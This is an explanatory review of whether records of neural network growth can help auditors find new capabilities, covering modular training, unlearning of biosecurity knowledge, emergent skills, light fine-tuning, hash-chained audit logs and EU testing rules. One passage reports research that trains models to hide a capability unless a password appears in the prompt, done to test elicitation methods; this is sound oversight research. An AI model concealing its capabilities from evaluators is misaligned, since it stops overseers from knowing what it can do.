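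English and Spanish are unusually easy to tell apart. Shilov and colleagues also tried to isolate biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, where an article about medicine or chemistry may contain a lot of biology. At any given level of general performance, their model was worse at biology than filtered models, including one whose training data also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method needed about 5% more compute than ordinary training. Their model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn biology, the same as the strictly filtered model. A model treated with a standard unlearning method needed only 13 million.

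### Moving knowledge into new experts

These methods control learning from the start of training. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead add experts to a model that already has the knowledge they want to isolate. Their method, REX, makes a genuine growth step with a named purpose:

1. Compare how often the router picks each expert for hazardous text and for general text. An expert picked for 10% of hazardous tokens and 2% of general ones has a difference of 8 points. One picked for 12% and 11% is busier, but its difference is only 1 point.
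2. In each layer, copy the eight experts with the largest differences, and weaken the originals.
3. Continue training. Hazardous text updates only the copies, and general text updates only the original experts, with the copies hidden. Two penalties teach the router to keep the two kinds of text apart.
4. Remove the copies, then use an unlearning method to clean up what remains.

Jin and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions, on which guessing gets 25% right. One of their models, Intern-S2, originally got 83.4% of the biosecurity questions right.

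| Stage | With the added experts | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| After step 3 | 79.4% | 64.3% |
| After cleanup | 61.9% | 29.6% |

Before the cleanup, removing the added experts lowered the score by only 15 points, because the rest of the model still had much of the knowledge. In a control that removed eight random original experts from each layer instead, the model still scored 78.9%, so the added experts did matter. After the cleanup, putting the added experts back raised the score by 32 points, and by 48 points in another model, Qwen3.5. Restoring a part can show that it supplies a capability, and removing it shows whether the rest of the model has that capability too. An auditor needs both tests, because a part can supply a capability that is also stored elsewhere in the model.

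Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the full model on 250 million tokens of general instructions, excluding life-science material, with the added experts in place to absorb anything relevant. When the researchers removed those experts again, Intern-S2 scored 55.0% on biosecurity, up from 29.6%. That was much lower than the 82.0% scored by a model that had only been through unlearning, but a lot of the capability had still returned in the older parts of the network without a new growth step.

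The separation also removed some legitimate knowledge from the models. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the questions in MMLU, a general exam, but accounted for 57 to 75% of the drop in the models' scores.

### Adding capacity for every task

Progressive networks, which Rusu and colleagues introduced in 2016, gain a new column of layers for each task. The older columns stay frozen, but the new one can use their signals. Switching off the newest column restores the earlier network exactly, so an auditor can compare the network before and after that column was added. Removing an older column is less informative, because it may also harm performance on later tasks whose columns use its signals.

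The adapters in the GRAM experiments follow a similar principle. In the 800-million-parameter test, they worked about as well as GRAM when only one subject's adapter was on. When all four adapters were on together, results got worse on every subject. In a smaller test, it made little difference whether the added part was an adapter or a small block of neurons, and the training procedure mattered more.

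Adapters have an advantage for audits because each one is added to an existing model on a known date. GRAM's modules are present from the beginning, so a growth record would not show when one of them became useful. But how well an adapter isolates a capability still depends on the labels. When half of the labels were missing, the model learned the four subjects before it was frozen and any adapter was added.

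Another approach, used by FlexOlmo and Branch-Train-MiX, is to divide the training data into domains such as mathematics and code, train a separate expert on each, and merge the experts into one model. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) argues that domain labels can be ambiguous and hard to obtain for a whole training set, and that fixed domains make the model harder to use in new domains. Separate experts also need enough common knowledge to build on. DEMix, an earlier design without a shared core, had a compute ratio of only 0.18 on retained story topics, because each expert had to learn basic language from its own small share of the data.

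### Letting modules form without topic labels

Wang, Bhagia and Min trained a model called EMO using document boundaries instead of topic labels, reasoning that most documents stay within one subject. For each document, the router averages its expert scores over all the tokens and picks a pool of experts, perhaps 32 out of 127. It then sends each token only to experts in that pool. The pool size varies at random so that the model learns to work with groups of different sizes.

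The largest version of EMO had 14 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens. It scored about the same as a standard mixture of experts on exam questions (42.8% against 42.4%) but slightly lower on school mathematics (12.0% against 13.9%). When the researchers grouped tokens by which experts processed them, EMO's groups matched subjects such as health and US politics, while the standard model's groups matched features of grammar, such as prepositions.

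Keeping only the quarter of experts most relevant to a subject lowered EMO's score on exam questions by about one percentage point and the standard model's by more than ten. Five examples from a subject were enough to find those experts.

This is the only method here that could help an auditor find a subject nobody had named beforehand. If a new group of experts formed during training, the auditor could read the documents the model used it for and decide what to test. But the researchers analysed the finished model, so they didn't show when its groups formed. They also tested whether the chosen experts could handle a subject on their own, but not whether the discarded experts could handle it too. Wang, Bhagia and Min propose switching off groups for risky subjects but have not tried it.

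### Whether named modules would help an auditor

A log entry for a module could be much more useful than one based on the loss. It might read: "Added a virology module with 49 million parameters and trained it on 40 million tokens of virology papers. Switching it off makes the model about as weak at virology as one that never trained on those papers." The auditor would know which capability to test and which parameters to examine, and could repeat the ablation.

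But the reason in that entry is the developer's choice, and the model may not have needed the module. In the GRAM experiments, an ordinary model without modules learned the same four subjects about equally well. The modules determined where a model stored what it learned. These experiments therefore provide no evidence that a growth rule can detect a shortage of capacity.

They also provide little evidence about when a capability appears, because Roland and colleagues tested each GRAM model only at the end of training. An auditor could get this evidence by testing every checkpoint with the module on and off. Suppose the scores on a virology test were 30%, 32% and 45% with the module, and 30%, 31% and 33% without it. The module's contribution would be 0, 1 and 12 points, so most of it would have appeared between the second and third checkpoints. This method would work even if the network had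 not grown between those checkpoints.

The most serious limitation is that someone has to think of the capability first. *Selective modularity* (2025), a research agenda from members of the original gradient routing team, notes that the method requires labels for a concept as the model learns it. If nobody labeled examples of persuasion, the model would have no persuasion module, and the skill would probably develop in the core or spread over several modules. Absorption would help only if the skill were close to something labeled.

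A named capability may not have its own training data. Examples of planning, for instance, appear in recipes, military histories and software manuals. If a developer routed all of these texts to a planning module, the module would also learn cooking, history and programming. Sorting the texts by source instead would not produce a planning module. *Selective modularity* describes honesty and reasoning as too abstract to tie to particular words. Honesty is especially hard to label because it depends on what the model believes as well as on what the sentence says. The agenda suggests using a classifier to decide how strongly to route each piece of text, or writing artificial examples of the concept, but leaves open whether either would work.

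The tests so far have measured knowledge more than skill. Roland et al. and Shilov et al. measured how well models predict text on a subject, and Jin et al. used multiple-choice questions. Much of the ability to plan a laboratory experiment could be in the core rather than in a virology module.

To isolate capabilities that nobody has named, a developer could freeze a trained model and train one new module to hold everything learned afterwards. *Selective modularity* suggests something similar for fine-tuning. An auditor could switch the new module off to see how much the model had gained since the freeze, but would still have to work out what the new skills were.

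## Capabilities that appear without added capacity

An ordinary language model stays the same size throughout training. Its growth record would have one entry, for the creation of the network, and the model would learn everything after that. Such models are therefore a good test of the assumption that important capabilities require a growth step.

### Sudden changes at a fixed size

The best-known example is the formation of induction heads, which researchers described in 2022 and Barez and colleagues review. An attention head is part of a layer and determines which earlier tokens to draw on. If a text contains A B C and later A B, an induction head finds the first A B and helps the model predict C. Early in training, the models in the 2022 study predicted from how common each token was, and repeated text did not improve their predictions. Induction heads then formed between roughly 2.5 and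 5 billion tokens of training.

To measure the skill, the researchers took the loss on the 500th token of a text and subtracted the loss on the 50th. The extra context lowers the loss by 0.1 bits if those losses are 3.9 and 4.0 bits, and by 0.6 bits if they are 2.9 and 3.5. This score changed sharply as the heads formed, while the overall loss showed only a small bump.

The researchers also altered the architecture so that one layer could do what normally takes two. One-layer models then gained the skill, which they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it sooner. This partly supports the proposal, because it shows that a network can be too small for a particular skill. But the deeper models had enough layers from the start and still needed billions of training tokens to learn the skill.

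Grokking is a more extreme case. A small network learns modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. It soon gets its training examples right but stays near chance on new ones for a long time, before its accuracy on them rises sharply. During this long period, a general method gradually forms alongside the memorised answers. Accuracy jumps once the method is complete and training has removed the memorised answers. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the numerical findings carry over to large language models, which train on far more data with far fewer repetitions.

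Language models can also learn grammar suddenly. In experiments with BERT, attention patterns that follow sentence structure formed abruptly, before scores on a grammar test improved. Suppressing those patterns delayed the improvement. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports that in one variant, the model learned to use contexts of different lengths in distinct jumps, while its validation loss fell smoothly.

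### Whether the jumps are real

Some sudden gains come from how researchers score a test. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the chance that each token is right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of correct answers rises from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts how Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this argument to challenge many reports of emergent abilities. An auditor would still care about such a jump, because someone who needs a complete, working answer can't do much with one that is 70% right.

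The scoring method doesn't explain every case. The same paper found simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, such as vocabulary and word length, during the training of small transformers. Barez and colleagues conclude that sharp changes also appear in continuous scores, in losses on individual examples and inside models, though it is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism. A sharp jump can also be the combined effect of many attention heads that each change gradually.

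Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the transformers split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not, although models of the same size differed only in their random seeds. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

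They found a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and output stage in 80 different ways, then trained each copy on a mixture of news and multiple-choice exam questions. When questions made up 5% of the data, most copies scored close to zero because they could not produce answers in the right format. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, and above 20%, all of them scored around the level of guessing or better. Model size stayed the same throughout, so the data alone determined whether the copies reliably learned the format.

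### Gains hidden in a smooth loss curve

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) argues that sudden gains are common but that averaging over all the data hides them. Its method, POLCA, divides the change in each example's loss between checkpoints among the directions in which the weights moved. If the loss on an example fell by 0.30 bits, the method might attribute 0.25 to movement in one direction and 0.05 to another. It then groups examples whose losses fell at similar times because of movement in the same direction.

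One test of POLCA used a model that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated them only by digit position. POLCA also picked out the examples that require carrying a digit, a skill the ordinary curves didn't reveal. It found interpretable groups in English text too. Researchers don't have to name a skill before using POLCA, but they have to work out afterwards what the examples in a group have in common.

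### The same skill at different times

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined when Pythia models learned to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds each. Some of the smaller models never learned the task. All the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters did, but at different points in training. Larger models learned it sooner on average.

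To find out what the models had been missing, the researchers compared the first checkpoint that could do a task with the one just before it. They selected the 16 attention heads that mattered most and made those heads in the earlier checkpoint attend to the same tokens as in the later one, without changing any weights. This recovered most of the gain, so the earlier checkpoint lacked little except the right attention patterns. A growth rule that added neurons at that point would have wrongly recorded a lack of capacity.

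Auditors may also be unable to use earlier models to predict when a capability will appear. If two training runs have the same growth schedule but different random seeds, the same capability may appear early in one and late in the other, or in only one of them.

### Changes that continue after accuracy levels off

A network can also change internally while its test scores stay level. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied how three language models with about a billion parameters learned subject–verb agreement, such as preferring "the keys are" to "the keys is". Their method has four steps:

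1. Choose checkpoints where the model's accuracy or the activity in its middle layer changes sharply.
2. Train a crosscoder on the middle-layer activity from two or three of these checkpoints together. A crosscoder is a small network that describes the activity as a combination of a few features from a shared list, here of 16,384. Sharing the list makes it possible to compare the same feature at different checkpoints.
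3. Estimate how much switching off each feature would weaken the model's preference for the correct word at each checkpoint.
4. Divide each feature's effect at a checkpoint by its total effect across the checkpoints.

Suppose a feature has effects of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.4 at three checkpoints. The shares of its total effect are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, so it matters mostly at the last checkpoint.

| Model | Checkpoints, by tokens of training | Accuracy levelled off after about |
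|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion | 4 billion |
| OLMo | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion | 33 billion |
| BLOOM | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion | 55 billion |

Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to more than 90% by 4 billion tokens and then stayed stable, but its features kept changing. Early features often responded to fragments of words, such as "-ans" in "vans", while later ones responded to grammatical categories, such as nouns formed from verbs. The shares of a preposition-detecting feature's effect at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens were 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99, so nearly all of its effect came after accuracy had levelled off. In BLOOM, which learned from text in many languages, different languages shared more of their important features at 341 billion tokens than at 55 billion, although accuracy was similar.

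These changes do not prove that the model gained new capabilities. It may have found another way to do the same task, or the new features may support skills that the grammar tests did not cover. The measured effects are approximations, and people had to interpret the features. Bayazit and colleagues examined only one layer. Training a crosscoder on three checkpoints took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, and they expect difficulty comparing many checkpoints of models with more than 7 billion parameters. Still, an auditor who relied on flat test scores and an empty growth record would have missed these changes.

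### How much information it takes to reach a capability

Much of what a model can do becomes usable only after pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers then use examples and feedback to train the model to follow instructions and solve problems. This second stage is called post-training, and neither stage normally adds parameters.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how close a model is to a capability by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with the model's help:

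C(T at δ | θ) = the smallest length of P for which the score of P with access to θ is at least δ

T is the task, δ is the required score, θ is the model's weights and P is the program. The complexity is very low if a one-line prompt is enough to get 90% of mathematics problems right, and enormous if the only way to reach that score is to replace all the weights.

No procedure can calculate the shortest length exactly, so the researchers built many programs and recorded their lengths and scores. The programs were Python scripts, and standard software libraries did not count towards the length. Anything else a script needed did, and there were three kinds:

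- Prompts, with instructions or worked examples in compressed form.
- Training examples, which the script used to fine-tune the model. The model's own predictions compressed them, so examples it already predicted well took few bits.
- Adapters trained for the task.

The tasks were school mathematics problems (GSM8K), translation from English to French, and following instructions. The models were SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and Olmo3, with 7 billion or 32 billion. The pre-trained models got between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems right without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%.

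Reaching the best score could take a much larger program. The pre-trained 7-billion-parameter model reached its highest score on mathematics, 67.6%, with a program of about 0.6 megabytes, and its highest score on instructions with about 3 megabytes. With random weights, the same architecture never got above 1.1% on mathematics. SmolLM3's mathematics score levelled off only at 6.2 gigabytes, about the size of the whole model stored at two bytes per parameter.

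Post-training greatly reduced these lengths. Programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that less than a kilobyte is enough for high performance. SmolLM3's best mathematics score also rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, so post-training probably taught the model something as well as making its existing skills easier to use.

The reduction may be partly due to overlap in the data, because both models' post-training included the training examples for the mathematics and instruction tests. The researchers also tried two other tasks to isolate this effect. All the lengths are upper limits, since shorter programs might exist. But gigabytes are millions of times larger than a kilobyte, and a growth record would be the same before and after.

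### Eliciting a skill or teaching it

A model that has a latent skill and one that lacks it can get the same score before fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues proposed excess description length as a way to tell them apart, since eliciting a skill should take far fewer bits than teaching it. *Bits That Count* tests this with models from several families, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Eliciting a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's maximum performance. The researchers also controlled whether models had relevant knowledge beforehand, and found that this caused the difference in information needed.

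*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures elicitation by counting trained parameters. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of it required training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

These measurements could help an auditor more than a count of added neurons. If a model gains a dangerous skill in a short fine-tuning run while absorbing very few bits, it probably had most of that skill already. But the auditor has to pick the skill and have training examples for it, and weak results may only mean that the elicitation method was poor. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that latent capabilities have sometimes been elicited long after a model's release. To test elicitation methods, they trained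 models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password, so they knew which capability was hidden.

### Learning with thirteen trained parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, pushed fine-tuning close to its lower limit. Their method, TinyLoRA, keeps the model's original weights frozen and changes each weight matrix W as follows:

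W′ = W + U S (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …) Vᵀ

The matrices U, S and V describe the strongest directions of W, and each P is a fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on. Many weight matrices can share these numbers, so a whole model can have as few as one trained parameter.

Training 13 such parameters raised the GSM8K score of a version of Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion parameters from 76% to 91%. The update is 26 bytes, the size of 26 letters of plain text. Training 120 parameters raised the score to 95%. These results came from reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve problems and gets a reward for correct answers. When the researchers trained it to imitate written solutions instead, it reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

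They suggest that a written solution contains many details that don't affect whether the answer is right, such as its wording, and that the model has to learn them all. A reward contains much less information. If the model makes four attempts at a problem, the rewards contain at most four bits.

The same model also improved on harder tests:

| Trained parameters | Average on six mathematics tests | AIME 2024, a competition |
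|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 3.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% | 16.0% |
| 196 | 53.2% | 16.7% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 20.0% |

Training only thirteen parameters gave about two thirds of the average gain from training all of them. Those 26 bytes seem too few to contain a method for solving competition problems, so the model must already have had most of what it needed. Some of the gain may also come from presenting answers in the expected form. In this second set of results, the untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K rather than 76%, so its score depended on how the researchers tested it. Qwen models also needed fewer trained parameters than Llama models, and Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have processed similar problems during pre-training.

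The fewer bits an update takes, the tighter the guarantee researchers can prove about performance on new problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to tighten this guarantee.

A strict growth record might list the 13 parameters as an addition, but a developer could merge them into the existing weights, leaving the network the same size. Even if they were listed, an entry for 13 parameters would look trivial next to one for a billion, so the size of an addition is a poor guide to how urgently an auditor should run tests.

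### Gains at the time of use

Some capabilities appear without any change to the weights. The shortest programs in the task-complexity study were mostly prompts. Developers can also let a model reason for longer, make several attempts or use tools. Suppose a model writes a working program in one attempt out of ten. If it can run tests to recognise a working program, and its attempts are independent, 20 attempts give it an 88% chance of success (1 − 0.9²⁰). An evaluation that allowed only one attempt would measure a success rate of 10%.

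Raising the level of effort can therefore produce a new capability without further training. Wider use similarly makes rare behaviour more likely to appear. Barez and colleagues describe a method that uses a small sample of queries to forecast the risk of harmful responses, such as help with a dangerous chemical synthesis, across up to a thousand times as many queries.

A growth record would therefore miss capabilities that come from reorganising old weights, light tuning, better prompts, longer reasoning or tools. Even a complete training log would miss the last three, since the change may come from a customer who connects the model to new software.

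### Keeping the network near its minimum size

A defender of the proposal could reply that these models had plenty of spare capacity. If a growth rule kept a network just large enough for what it had already learned, a new capability would be more likely to require a logged growth step.

There is some evidence that a model's size limits what it can learn. *Does Your Model Generalize or Memorize* reports that the maximum number of bits a model could memorise was proportional to its number of parameters. Some skills also require a minimum model size. In the addition experiments, one-layer models could not handle the longer numbers however wide they were, and successful runs first appeared with three layers. If an auditor knew that a skill needed three layers, they could rule it out in a two-layer model.

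Larger models can also be easier to unlock. Morris and colleagues found that bigger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best performance. On the six mathematics tests, training 16 parameters gave a 3-billion-parameter model about 29% of the gain from full fine-tuning, while training 13 gave the 7-billion-parameter model about 66%. Keeping a network small might therefore make light tuning less powerful. But training only 252 parameters gave the smaller model 80% of the gain. Slack would have to be less than a ten-millionth of the network to prevent this.

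Staying near the minimum would also make the timing of capabilities less predictable. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the smallest size at which any run succeeded was well below the size at which most did. Baherwani and colleagues found that smaller models learned skills later and less reliably. A growth step could make a skill possible, but the skill might appear much later, after the next growth step, or never. An auditor who tested only right after each entry could easily miss it, as with the delayed benefits of added experts in large models.

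A full network can also free capacity for a new capability. Grokking networks replace memorised answers with a general method, and the network that de Lambilly and Duffner examined ended up more accurate while using far fewer weights. Zhao and colleagues suggest that skills compete for capacity in small models, and that the data and the random seed influence which skills a model learns. If so, changing the data could replace one capability with another even in a network with no spare capacity.

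Keeping a large model at its minimum size would be hard because the minimum probably changes during training, as compressibility did in the Pythia models that Urdshals and colleagues studied. A growth rule would have to follow these changes closely, but developers have grown large language models in a few huge steps. Just after a developer doubles a model's size, half of its parameters are new, so it probably has a lot of spare capacity.

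Researchers could test the reply directly by training several copies of a growing network near its minimum size and several at twice that size, then counting the capabilities that appear between growth steps. If the smaller networks gained clearly fewer, an auditor would have some reason to test less often between steps. None of the experiments described here included that comparison, and even a favourable result would not cover capabilities gained through tuning or tools added after training.

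## What a growth record would contain and how it could be checked

The closest thing to a working growth record is part of SoftModel, a continual-learning system that Xie, an independent researcher, described in August 2026. All the experiments ran on one laptop, with networks of a few dozen to about 58,000 parameters.

### A small system with a ledger

SoftModel's networks can gain neurons, layers, inputs, attention heads, answer categories, or a small network nested inside a single neuron. All of these additions except new answer categories are function-preserving, and in tests they changed the outputs by no more than rounding error. A new answer category has to take its probability from the existing categories, but SoftModel gives it such a low starting score that their probabilities shift by less than 0.001.

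To propose where to grow, the system measures how consistently training moves each neuron's input weights:

instability = 1 − (size of the average change) / (average size of a change)

Suppose the last four changes to a weight were +1, −1, +1 and −1. Their average is 0 and their average size is 1, so the instability is 1. If all four changes were +1, the instability would be 0. Xie interprets high instability as a sign that the data are pulling the neuron in contradictory directions. Too high a learning rate can also make weights swing back and forth, so high instability doesn't prove that the network is too small.

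The system first applies a proposed change to a working copy, while an older version stays in use. It scores both on the most recent held-out examples and replaces the version in use only if the working copy does strictly better. In one run, a network grew from 65 to 147 parameters and passed this test three times. A fourth attempt failed because the version in use already got every recent held-out example right.

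For each growth step, a ledger records the relative fall in the remaining error after a fixed amount of further training. When the system chooses between kinds of growth, the ledger also records the signals, forecasts and settings at the time. An auditor could compare the reason for a growth step with its result.

Xie points out two ways a bad change can pass. After many attempts on the same few examples, one may pass by luck. The person who trains the network can also supply the held-out examples, so a dishonest operator could choose ones that favour the change.

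### Reasons before a growth step and gains after it

SoftModel's most important result for auditors is that a short trial did not show the value of new capacity before it was adopted. Xie enlarged one of two copies of a network, then gave both the same brief training. The enlarged copy's advantage was 0.009 ± 0.017 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero. Over a long training run, the extra capacity gave an advantage of about 0.1 nats.

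On another task, in which new categories kept arriving, the short trial used a narrow sample of recent examples, which made the trial copies much worse at everything else. Across eight trials, their loss rose from 4.4–8.2 to 10.5–22.8.

Xie therefore moved the test to after the growth step. An enlarged candidate trains alongside the version in use, on the same data, and replaces it at the first scheduled check where it scores higher. The system keeps the old version for a while in case the new one performs poorly. The table compares this rule with two that relied on short trials, using five runs of each. The changing data were artificial, and the stable data were daily temperatures.

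| Growth rule | Changing data: runs in which growing beat a fixed network | Stable data |
|---|---|---|
| Short trial | 3 of 5 | All 8 additions did harm |
| Short trial with stricter conditions | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 runs ended worse than without growth |
| Candidate trained alongside | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 runs ended worse than without growth |

The more cautious rules prevented most of the harm but also lost most of the benefit. Proving that an addition helps takes time, and the fixed network keeps learning in the meantime.

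A growth record should also contain gains measured at several fixed times, on the tests that matter to the auditor as well as on the loss, because one measurement after the growth step is not enough. In an early experiment, a network that had grown scored 0.57 on a mid-run exam, against 0.47 for the same network without the addition. Three quarters of the way through the run, the grown network's score had fallen to 0.18, and it finished at 0.37, while the network without the addition finished at 0.57. In another case, an addition passed a check of its loss after 3,000 examples, but the network's exam score later fell by 0.04.

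The experiments also tested whether networks grow when they need more capacity. Xie predicted in advance that networks would grow wider on more complex tasks, but they did not. When the networks started out far too small, the trigger fired in all five runs, but the system accepted additions in only two, where error fell by 35% and 64%. In the other three, training during the trial had made the candidate worse. The trigger therefore detected a real shortage, but the trial often failed to confirm it.

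Internal signals were similarly mixed as an early warning. When the data changed partway through a run, signals from the attention heads left their normal range before the error did in 11 of 15 runs. But they also left it in 13 of 15 runs in which the data did not change. An auditor who ran a test after every such alarm would waste most of the tests.

Xie could forecast whether a network needed more neurons or more layers by comparing a short trial with a longer one, because the benefit of extra layers tended to appear later. Trials of a single length gave no indication of which was needed. The comparison worked in all three runs on a task that required the same operation six times in a row, the only task on which Xie tested it.

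### How far one small study can carry

Of the 64 claims in Xie's final tally, 35 have support, 20 hold only within stated limits and 4 remain open after failed tests. The other 5 are diagnostic or background entries. Publishing the failures makes the other results more believable, but there are several reasons for caution. One person designed the system, the tests and the pass marks, and most comparisons used three to five runs. Most of the evidence that the pass marks were set before the results came in is in a private archive, which editors and reviewers can see on request. In one set of experiments, some pass marks and results entered the archive only minutes apart.

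Some of the successes are also modest. In the longest experiment, networks that started with 12,020 parameters ended with four to five times as many. They overtook a fixed network in four of five runs, but only once they were 1.5 to 4.3 times its size. An early win over a small transformer in all five runs became roughly a tie when the transformer could also learn to estimate its own uncertainty.

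The study shows that it is possible to record triggers, refusals and later gains. The finding that short trials are uninformative is a warning for larger models, but may not apply to all of them. For example, when InfiX AI added layers to its language model, the loss fell below its earlier level within 100 training steps.

### Logs that outsiders can verify

Prototypes of general-purpose logs for language models already exist. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log that covers a model's whole life, from collecting data to handling incidents after release. Software automatically records technical events, such as the start of a training run, a test result or a saved checkpoint. People add decisions, such as an approval or a waiver of a normal safety rule, with the reason and the name of the person responsible.

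Ojewale and colleagues do not list changes in a network's size among their events, but their format allows additions for particular uses. A growth record could have its own event type, and a regulator could require approval before each large growth step. They also released a small program that plugs into common training software and records events as they happen. They describe this demonstration as much less than a full governance system.

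The log uses a hash chain to reveal later changes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different code. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If a developer edits entry 12, its hash no longer matches the hash stored in entry 13, so anyone who recalculates the chain will notice.

Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, measured about 22 microseconds to record an event and 1.2 seconds to check a chain of 100,000 events. The check also detected all 2,000 alterations in a test that edited, reordered, deleted and inserted entries. A log of 4,000 growth steps would be easy to protect in this way and would take very little computing time.

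Someone who controls the storage of a hash chain can change an entry and then recalculate every later hash. A developer could guard against this by sending the newest hash to a regulator every week, because a rewritten chain would no longer match the regulator's copies. It is harder to guard against entries that were false when first recorded. As Nakrani explains, the method assumes honest recording, so these entries will pass every check.

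### Tests during training today

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to testing at growth steps. Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), describes model evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle". The chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause harm on a very large scale. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the developer of such a model writes a safety framework that provides for lighter tests at "appropriate trigger points", followed by a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market. A developer could make each growth step a trigger point.

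Developers don't have to follow the code. They may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act itself is binding. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that on 24 August the EU's AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information.

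Someone inside the company could also check a growth record. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a developer must assign under the code: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people who hold these responsibilities must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Checking growth records would fit under assurance, since the team that decides when to grow a model should not be the only one to judge its own reasons.

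Outside testers often get much less time and access. In July 2026 some told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they had only days with a model before its release, down from weeks. They often share one connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation company Apollo Research argues that testing just before release is too late, because a dangerous model could already do harm during training or internal tests.

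A few evaluators now work inside companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, each with an agreed scope. Evaluators with this kind of access could check a growth record if their scope included training logs and checkpoints.

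### A sample entry

The example entry below combines the parts described above. It uses invented numbers for a large language model that gains eight layers partway through training.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Growth step | Step 2, after 5 trillion tokens |
| Trigger and its value | Validation loss fell by 0.006 bits per token over the last 100 billion tokens. The threshold for growth is 0.010. |
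| Addition | Eight layers with 2 billion parameters, copied from layers 13–20, with output weights of zero |
| Rejected alternative | 16 more experts per layer, with a predicted gain of 0.004 bits per token |
| Data in use | Mixture 14: 60% web pages, 25% code, 15% mathematics. No change for the next 400 billion tokens. |
| Predicted gain | 0.020 bits per token after 400 billion tokens |
| Measured gain over a copy without the addition | 0.001 bits after 10 billion tokens, 0.008 after 100 billion, 0.018 after 400 billion |
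| Files for checking | Hashes of both checkpoints, the code, the data order and the previous entry |

The developer would fill in the first six fields before training resumed and lock them with a hash, so nobody could adjust the prediction to fit the result. Later entries would record the measured gains.

As with InfiX-V1, slowing gains alone would not show that the model was too small. The copy without the addition trains on the same data for the same number of tokens. A fully fair comparison would also train that copy for longer, to match the computation used to train the larger model.

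The same entry would include capability tests. All the scores after the growth step are from 400 billion tokens later.

| Test | Before growth | With the addition | Copy without the addition | Addition switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step mathematics | 31% | 46% | 39% | 34% |
| Writing software exploits | 4% | 11% | 5% | 5% |
| French translation | 71% | 73% | 73% | 72% |

Exploit writing rose by 7 points, of which the copy without the addition gained only 1, so nearly all of that improvement depended on growth. This would be a good reason to run more thorough cybersecurity tests. An auditor who compared only the first two columns would probably look at mathematics first because it rose by 15 points, but the copy also gained 8 of those points.

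Switching off the new layers lowers the mathematics score by 12 points, although growth raised it by only 7. The enlarged model now uses those layers for skills that the smaller copy learned without them. As with the virology modules, an auditor would need the smaller copy for comparison as well as the ablation.

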